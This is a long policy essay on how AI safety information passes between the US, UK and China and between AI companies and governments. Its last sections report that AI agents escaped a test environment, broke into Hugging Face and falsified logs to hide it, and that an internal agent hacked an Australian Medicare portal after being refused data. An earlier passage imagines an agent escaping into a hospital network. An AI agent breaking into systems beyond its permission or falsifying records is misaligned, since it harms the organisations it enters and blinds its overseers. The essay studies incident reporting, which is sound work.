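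The official's account may also explain why AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the story broke. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far, but it is still an inference that the same policy kept the model from AISI.

### What the developers had promised

AISI had access through voluntary agreements, and the government has said little about their terms. According to a parliamentary answer by Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, AISI was testing models before and after release in October 2025 and had tested more than 30 since November 2023. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI described their voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen their models' safeguards that same month. The developers had given testers deep access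 to their systems for some of this work.

These descriptions show that developers regularly shared models with AISI, but not that they had promised to share every one. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had provided for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government did not give a "running commentary" on the models it tested. This may be reasonable, since developers might share less if every unreleased model became news. But the policy also meant that when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, Britain could not point to a published promise that the company had broken.

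The agreements' second weakness was that the US government was not a party to them, so it broke no promise to AISI by asking the companies to withhold models. The June directive would have overridden even a binding contract.

In September, however, the White House reportedly made a request, which the companies could legally have refused. They had strong reasons to comply. Anthropic had lost its two best models for much of June. Earlier in the year, in a separate dispute, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, according to Minval Politika. Another order like June's would have been very damaging then, whereas there was no penalty for disappointing AISI. RUSI had argued after the June directive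 that developers with no common standard on access would each have to negotiate with Washington alone, and that a company in Anthropic's position would have little leverage.

A British law requiring developers to submit models could not have freed Anthropic from the American order in June, but it would have given the company a legal reason to turn down the request in September. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator with the power to compel access. But developers may be more guarded with a regulator than with a partner. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers to request information and evaluate models, but RUSI found that laboratories were reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator.

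A company can also promise to resist its own government. Microsoft told European customers in 2025 that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A promise like this makes a cut-off slower and more public, which might discourage a government from ordering one. But customers would still lose the service if the company lost in court, or if the court left the order in force during the case.

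### The American case for going first

The official who spoke to Politico said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before those flaws are fixed. If American defenders have it first, they can repair their systems before anyone else can use it to attack them. Each extra organisation with access also adds a place from which someone could steal or misuse the model, even if that organisation is friendly.

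This is a reasonable argument for a short head start, but a weaker one for keeping AISI out until the American review has finished. AISI also looks for flaws and may find some that American testers miss. For instance, it had recently published work on unsanctioned behaviour by agents running Mythos 5. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so they stay exposed to the same flaws while the Americans make repairs. If AISI's staff use a model on the developer's computers, they never hold its weights, so a spy among them could steal much less than Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

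The official gave another reason, "Because they're American companies", which is about ownership and has little to do with security. On this view, the United States is entitled to see its own industry's products first, and many governments with such an industry would probably want the same. This reason is a danger for allies because it would still apply however much AISI improved its security.

The June directive is harder to defend. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, it was dangerous whoever used it, and a rule based on nationality would not have stopped an American criminal. Anthropic called the flaw minor and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the people who signed the open letter were specialists in the field. The government might reply that it most feared use by foreign intelligence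 services, and that a crude order was the fastest way to shut them out while it learned more.

Some observers wondered whether the government was simply punishing Anthropic. In the Pentagon dispute, a federal judge had found that the measures against the company appeared designed to punish it and did not address a real security concern, according to Computer Weekly. But OpenAI also had to release GPT-5.6 in stages in June because of government concerns, Axios reports. This suggests the quarrel with Anthropic was at most part of the reason, and that officials were becoming more cautious about advanced models generally.

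### British and European objections

British ministers were careful not to criticise Washington publicly, but the government source in the Financial Times report said national security officials were privately alarmed about Mythos 5.1 and feared a trend in which AISI would stop getting the most advanced models. Officials also worried that the British economy would suffer if the country's access to these models fell behind. These accounts are anonymous, but they are consistent with the Cabinet Office's decision to order a risk assessment.

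Politicians outside the government spoke more freely. After the June directive, Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had created a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government but did not directly address the security concern. She said that Britain should build technologies "that no one else can do without", which would give it something to bargain with. The government told the Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, split between companies and hardware.

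The European Commission objected in June, saying that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission was in a weaker position than AISI, since it was still negotiating for access to Mythos at the start of July and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls so that they could apply similar standards, instead of having controls imposed on them.

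RUSI argued more broadly that restrictions on allies could weaken America's own position. Countries that cannot rely on American models have more reason to build their own or to adopt Chinese ones, whose developers often publish the weights. A group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, had already announced plans for a fully British frontier model. Building one would repeat what happened after 1946, when the loss of American help pushed Britain into building its own atomic bomb. Unlike a bomb, though, a frontier model quickly falls behind unless its owner keeps spending on new ones. Britain may build a useful model and still need American ones.

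The University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than through commercial contracts. The promise would then at least come from the government that can block a transfer. But even that promise may not last. India had a formal agreement with the US government to supply fuel for its Tarapur reactors, and still lost the supply.

### Why access came back

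On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He said Britain had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, said this reversed a policy that had required White House approval first. The Telegraph, which broke the story, described the new arrangement as preferential access for AISI.

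It is less clear what the Americans had agreed to. Narayan's word "retain" implies that Britain had never lost its access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers had not confirmed a wider loss. The one model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. If the September request asked developers to wait only until the American review was over, AISI could have received some models in October because the reviews had finished, without any change in policy.

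Most of the evidence for a real reversal suggests that lobbying caused it. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had pressed for the change, and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* also says it followed his lobbying. Narayan credited talks at the United Nations in New York and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. All of this happened within a few weeks of the announcement, so the timing fits. But the British government had a strong incentive to present the outcome as a diplomatic success, and no American official has publicly confirmed or contradicted this account.

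The lobbying was probably easier because both sides benefited. AISI had several years of experience with the leading models, so the United States and its companies could learn from its tests with little effort. But AISI had been just as useful in September, when the White House reportedly asked developers to hold their models back, so something else must have changed. British pressure is the best explanation in the public record. AISI's usefulness may have given American officials a reason to say yes once ministers asked, much as Britain's hydrogen bomb helped Macmillan in 1957.

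The companies had their own reasons to keep working with Britain. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that on 24 October the government announced a biosecurity laboratory worth about $134 million, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic would also provide up to about twice that value in credits for using their models. The announcement also included roughly $160 million in extra funding for AISI. It came too late to show why access had returned, although the parties must have been discussing the laboratory for some time. Closer ties of this kind could make the next cut-off more damaging for the developers. They would also leave more British work dependent on models that Washington can cut off.

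The new arrangement seems to be as voluntary as the old one. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said Narayan's October announcement contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On 30 November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Six weeks could be long enough for both American and British testers to examine the model, if Anthropic gives it to AISI and the White House does not ask the company to wait.

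## How a change of US government altered AI information exchange

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to hold models back from British testers. The administration had been in office for 20 months by then, so a change of government cannot directly explain the request. January 2025, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, is a better test of how such a change affects information exchange, because the United States was then exchanging AI safety information with its allies and had begun to talk to China. The exchange with allies continued under new names and with a narrower purpose. Trump let the talks with China lapse for well over a year before they resumed.

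### What the allies had promised

Both exchanges date from November 2023. At Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. They said they would identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. They did not promise to share models, test results or warnings with one another, so it is hard to see how a signatory could clearly break the declaration.

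The Bletchley summit also led to a regular survey of research, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The experts rely mostly on published research, so no government can end the survey by withholding its information, but governments also learn little from it that they could not have found elsewhere.

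The memorandum that Britain and the United States signed on 1 April 2024 was more specific. The two countries would jointly develop tests for the most advanced models, and their institutes planned a joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to Akin's *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024). The exercise was a modest start, but it did not require any developer's agreement.

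The institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports on them in November and December 2024. Among other things, they checked whether the models could help with dangerous biology or cyber attacks. The two governments were exchanging test methods and results, although the memorandum did not entitle either institute to see a model.

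A wider network of national institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. Its members ran a pilot test together on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. Two teams can get different scores for the same model because they word the questions differently or allow it a different number of attempts. A government that wants to rely on a partner's result needs to know how large these differences are.

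### New names

The new administration was openly unenthusiastic about AI safety. In February 2025 the vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about it. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain, whose Labour government had been in office since the previous July. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute and gave it the additional job of defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

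Britain's AISI changed little when "Safety" in its name became "Security". Its scope narrowed, as the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks and leave out bias and freedom of speech. But it kept testing models and publishing results, and it has worked under Rishi Sunak, who founded it, and then under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham.

The American institute's record is more mixed. Its first director left in February 2025, and the administration cut staff at its parent agency, NIST, that spring. But testing continued, and more developers signed up in May 2026. The institute also kept publishing at first. In September 2025, three months after it was renamed, it released a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The silence that members of Congress asked about in August 2026 began later, so the renaming is a poor explanation for it.

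Allies lose more when the institute stops publishing than when it changes its name. Britain can still ask American officials for results privately, but a country without close ties to the United States may have to rely on the published reports alone.

NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of its industry consortium, which had more than 280 member organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the consortium will now work on adoption and innovation as well as measurement. Much of the old agenda has survived under headings that the administration prefers. One of the six task groups still deals with chemical and biological security, and another with the flaws of generative AI, including bias.

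The network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still has ten members, including the United States. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, where they demonstrated evaluation tools and discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They also finished their first best-practice guidance on time. Few AI pledges come with a date, but Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, had said in April that Britain would publish best practice at that meeting (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

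Guidance on testing is fairly safe to share, though, because it doesn't have to include any developer's secrets. The network's survival is good evidence that the Trump administration will tolerate technical cooperation with allies, but weak evidence that it will keep telling them what it learns about the most capable American models.

Meanwhile, the US and British governments had renewed their cooperation through a September 2025 memorandum on technology, which included a partnership between the two institutes. That December, the US paused the wider deal because of trade disputes, including one over British food standards. Linking the partnership to a larger package had exposed it to trade disputes that had nothing to do with AI. Anthropic still gave AISI access to Mythos the following April, because that access depended on the company and not on the memorandum.

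Britain was already looking for other partners. After AISI's evaluation of Mythos attracted interest abroad, Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this did not weaken the relationship with the United States. These middle powers can share costs and methods with AISI, but none of them has a model like Mythos for AISI to test.

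### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up a channel for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two governments held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and four attendees told the newspaper that the Americans were quickly disappointed. The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

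Biden and Xi found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024 they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement covered only that decision, not how far AI might help to detect an attack or advise the person deciding. It required no exchange of information and no checks. If neither government had wanted to give the decision to a machine, the promise required them to give up nothing, and we learn little from the fact that neither has renounced it.

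Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested, and no second round took place in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks planned for September 2026 as the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration. Nobody had repudiated the Geneva talks, but they had produced no permanent office or regular timetable, so the new administration could end them by not scheduling another round.

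Military talks between the same countries on safety at sea and in the air survived the change of president that ended the AI talks. American and Chinese officers have held these talks under an agreement signed in 1998. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, though neither country had changed government. They resumed in April 2024, and the two sides have met twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The military talks had a standing agreement, an annual routine and officers who dealt with near-collisions as part of their job.

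### Three summits in 2026

By May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, American and Chinese officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel for AI. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted the discussions. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was almost no support among Washington policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy at Biden's State Department and taken part in the Geneva talks, said the administration should approach China with "clear-eyed expectations".

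Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and more than 400 beef facilities, but does not mention AI. China then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026)). An American official who later read only the White House list would not have known there was a dialogue to continue.

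China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and US officials held AI talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, concentrated on a channel for incidents. After the summit, the White House announced this channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November.

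The two governments used different terms for the dialogue. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the agreement on the incident channel to both governments. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel therefore had no more legal force than the Bletchley declaration.

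On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

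Bessent did not offer China test results or access to any model. Methods are easier to share, but sharing them with a rival is still risky, because a good test of whether a model can break into computer networks is also a convenient way to train a model to do it.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. Three days earlier the United States had announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Export controls had dominated the Geneva talks in 2024, but this time China's summary of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The newspaper also reported that the two sides had agreed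 in principle to "explore" a way of notifying each other of incidents, though it remained unclear what this would cover or how it would work. This commitment is weaker than the one the White House had announced in September.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This understanding appeared in no written statement after the meeting, as the US-funded broadcaster VOA points out, whereas the Hyde Park aide-mémoire was at least a signed document, although the Americans lost it.

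Bessent also changed how he described the understanding, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but might comply with the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

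A fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said about two weeks beforehand that Xi would attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). The two leaders still had to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so AI was one of several issues competing for their time.

### How a warning would travel

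If an American company were testing an AI agent and the agent escaped its restricted environment into a Chinese hospital's network, five things would have to happen before a warning could help.

The company has to notice, which may take time because an agent can interfere with the evidence. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs.

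The company then has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The practices that NIST and its partners published in October are voluntary. A company that fears lawsuits or a new licensing order has good reason to keep investigating before it reports an incident.

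Officials next have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to the other country. Triolo suggested that countries would likely report an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the example, Triolo's test would require a warning as soon as the agent got in, whereas Chan's might not require one until the agent caused serious harm. Taken literally, Triolo's test would also require Washington to tell Beijing about the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, which Washington might be very reluctant to do.

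A specific office then has to contact its counterpart. Triolo thought this would require dedicated technical staff, either in existing institutes or in new regulators. CAISI is the obvious American candidate because it already deals with the developers, but it has a small budget and would need people on call at night. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders.

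Finally, the Chinese officials must decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose might also call it an accident. If they do, they can disconnect the hospital's network and ask how the agent got in. The most helpful details could also reveal what the model can do, and perhaps a flaw that other Chinese agencies could use. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

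Only the plan for a direct channel is public. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what the notifications would contain. The governments have also not said publicly which offices would run the channel, whether companies would have to report to them, or what a receiver may do with the information. They could settle some of this by first exchanging accounts of past incidents while nothing urgent is happening, so that each side learns what the other considers serious. Experts told VOA that such an exchange would be a reasonable result for the November meeting.

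Beijing suspended the maritime talks in 2022, at a moment of high tension, when an accident at sea would have been most dangerous. If either government treats the AI channel as a favour it can withdraw in protest, the channel may likewise be unavailable when it is most needed.

### Alarm or friendship

The two main explanations for the revival of the talks with China are that Mythos frightened both governments and that Trump and Xi get on well. The first explains the timing better. Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in South Korea in October 2025, but their governments did not start an AI dialogue until after Mythos appeared. Biden and Xi, who were never as warm, started one in 2024. So rapport between the leaders was not enough to start AI talks, and probably not necessary.

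The two governments may not have been alarmed about the same thing. Sullivan still thought in May 2026 that China worried less than the United States about losing control of AI. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which sounds more like fear of losing the race. A government with that fear might want talks mainly to learn about its rival or to argue about chips. Some Americans have a similar motive. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who said the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Each side may keep talking in order to learn about the other, but would then have a reason to say as little as possible.

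The leaders' relationship better explains the form of the agreements. They announced the dialogue around a summit, and the military understanding seems to have come out of their conversation. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, called diplomacy between the heads of state the anchor of the relationship, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, from a Los Angeles Times supplement of Chinese state media content. Their rapport may have helped the dialogue survive the November chip restrictions, although both governments also had trade deals to protect.

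If alarm is keeping the talks going, Trump's successor in January 2029 will have the same reason to continue them, and probably more capable models to worry about. But a few quiet years could ease that alarm and make the channel look unnecessary, and a president who thought the United States was about to win the race might not want to tell China anything. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, and that September's limited results might be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

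If the talks depend on friendship with Trump, both sides know when they will end. He cannot run again, so Chinese officials have reason to doubt that an American promise will last beyond January 2029, and they may start to withhold information before then. A successor might also regard the channel as part of a deal that was too soft on China. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University has already warned of renewed anti-China feeling in Washington. A president who cared more about AI safety than Trump does might want China's warnings about AI risks but still distrust the arrangement for sharing them.

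The successor's choice will also depend on what institutions exist by then. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to intervene in every dispute. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and a working group on military crisis communication had met in Washington at the start of November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If the AI dialogue had a similar group, with named officials and a date for its next meeting, a new president would at least have to decide to cancel it, whereas no such decision was needed in 2025.

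## How AI companies keep or drop promises to share safety information

A company usually has to disclose an AI incident or test result before the US government can warn China about the incident or share the result with the UK. AI companies have been promising to share such information since 2023, but mostly in terms so vague that it is hard to tell what would break the promise.

### Three promises

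In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined later. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) commits them to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. It sets no deadline and does not specify which governments. The only concrete step is to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, through which companies "can" also share news of emerging risks. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues. The commitments required so little that Trump could easily leave them in place when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

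At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu.ai, made even vaguer commitments about sharing. In the copy published as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they again promise "to work toward information sharing", this time without saying with whom. A later paragraph says they should give details that are too sensitive to publish to "trusted actors", including the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters, "as appropriate". An American company could therefore tell only the US government, and not Britain, which co-hosted the summit, and still claim to have kept its promise. The document set a date for the companies to publish their safety frameworks, which anyone could check, but no date for sharing anything privately.

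In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made a more specific promise. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into a developer's systems; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes.

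But the agreement is voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily tell how well it works. The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had "successfully shared" material, including collections of jailbreaks. It did not give the number of exchanges, their dates or the companies that contributed. It also planned to try sharing with AI companies outside the Forum. In May it was still working on that and exploring what it might share with governments.

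There is independent evidence of one exchange. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies used the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts at distillation. All three lose customers when someone copies their models, and none gains much by leaving the others exposed, so in the repeated game c is high and d is low. By contrast, a company that reports its own model's misbehaviour suffers embarrassment, while its rivals benefit from the information.

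### What the compliance studies found

On the first anniversary of the White House commitments, a journalist asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reported progress on testing and on watermarks for AI-generated content, but no meaningful transparency. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the replies, said it was unclear whether the companies would have done these things anyway.

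Bommasani then worked on a more systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. The average company met 53% of the indicators. The average for information sharing was also 53%, but this figure combines four very different results.

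| Information-sharing indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or similar mechanism | 16 (100%) |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 (43.8%) |
| Shares non-public information with a government | 2 (12.5%) |

All 16 companies earned the first point by joining the US AI Safety Institute's large consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members gave the government anything confidential there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing with a government, because they had signed memoranda that gave the institute direct access to their models. Google and Microsoft would probably score too if the companies were scored again now, since Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to similar testing in May 2026. That would double the share of companies that scored,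 from 12.5% to 25%.

A company scores zero in this study if it published no evidence of sharing, so one that briefed officials in secret would get the same score as one that told them nothing. The scores can also be too generous, because a yes-or-no indicator doesn't measure how much a company shares or how quickly.

### Two break-ins

OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 provide better evidence about speed. The break-in at Hugging Face began when two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune's coverage.

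Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out, on 20 July, that its own agents were responsible. These dates do not show when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face privately. But a promise to report incidents promptly would have been of little use before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

The Australian case is a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to disclose, because the company knew about the breach for about four weeks before telling the government. On 18 June, American time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's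 security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

Two weeks before that email, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, had published an open letter urging governments to share intelligence about AI-powered cyber attacks.

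The Australian government was also fairly slow. Services Australia noticed the email a day and a half after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until 19 September. Meanwhile, Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it unless both sides agreed. A government may have its own reasons to keep a warning quiet, so a company may have given one even if nothing has been made public.

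Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October over the company's late notice of a breach. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that the response "was not good enough" and that it was better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so even the late notice was useful.

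The delay did not clearly break any promise. The White House commitments mention governments but set no deadline. Under the Seoul text, the government OpenAI most clearly had to inform was its own. The Forum's agreement covers only Forum members. None of the three requires a company to tell an organisation that the company's model has entered its computers.

OpenAI has since made more specific promises. In September it disclosed six more incidents and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over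 $500,000 a day searching old records for more cases. OpenAI did all this while legislators in two countries were asking questions, so it is too early to know whether it will be as forthcoming when they stop.

### Why companies keep quiet

The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The Forum speaks for the companies, so it has an interest in asking for legal protection, but they do have reason to fear that a frank account of an incident could become evidence against them. Florida's attorney-general cited the Hugging Face attack when he asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026).

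Trade secrets are a more ordinary obstacle. To explain why a model misbehaved, a developer may have to describe how it trained the model, which its competitors would like to know. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so lawyers want a confidentiality agreement in place before the developer shares any details.

Competition law also makes it risky for rivals to talk. Companies are normally allowed to warn one another about a jailbreak, but a discussion of dangerous capabilities can lead to talk of when each plans to release its next model. If they all then delay, a regulator may suspect collusion. The Forum spent about a year defining what its members could exchange and setting up legal protections.

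Security can be a good reason to delay a warning, because anyone who reads about an unfixed flaw, even in a leaked copy, learns how to exploit it. This justifies limiting who gets the details, but it is a poor excuse for not telling the owner of a vulnerable system, who is the person able to fix the flaw.

Stock-market rules can push companies to share safety information or to withhold it. Since 2023, American listed companies have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. But the rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and information, so it may not apply when a company's AI agent breaks into someone else's computers. A company preparing to sell shares for the first time also has a reason to avoid bad news.

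### A legal shield that expired

Cybersecurity companies had similar worries about sharing, and Congress tried to remove those worries with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that follows the act's procedures cannot be sued for sharing technical signs of an attack with the government or other companies. The act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and keeps the information out of freedom-of-information releases.

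Congress had set the act to expire on 30 September 2025. Renewal had wide support, but Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, objected to a simple extension. The House included a short extension in a temporary spending bill, but the Senate did not pass the bill in time. The government shut down and the protection lapsed on 1 October.

The law that reopened the government on 12 November revived the act until 30 January 2026, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies faced three expiry dates within twelve months. They could still share information during the six-week gap, and what they had shared earlier stayed protected, but sharing anything new carried a legal risk that had not existed in September. Because the act depended on a spending bill, it could lapse without Congress deciding that sharing was a bad idea.

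Even when it is in force, the act covers AI risks only partly, because it deals with threats to computer systems. A jailbreak that helps someone steal data may be covered, but a discovery that a model can help design a pathogen probably is not. AI companies can fill some of the gap with contracts, as the Forum's members have, but a contract between six companies cannot stop an outsider from suing them.

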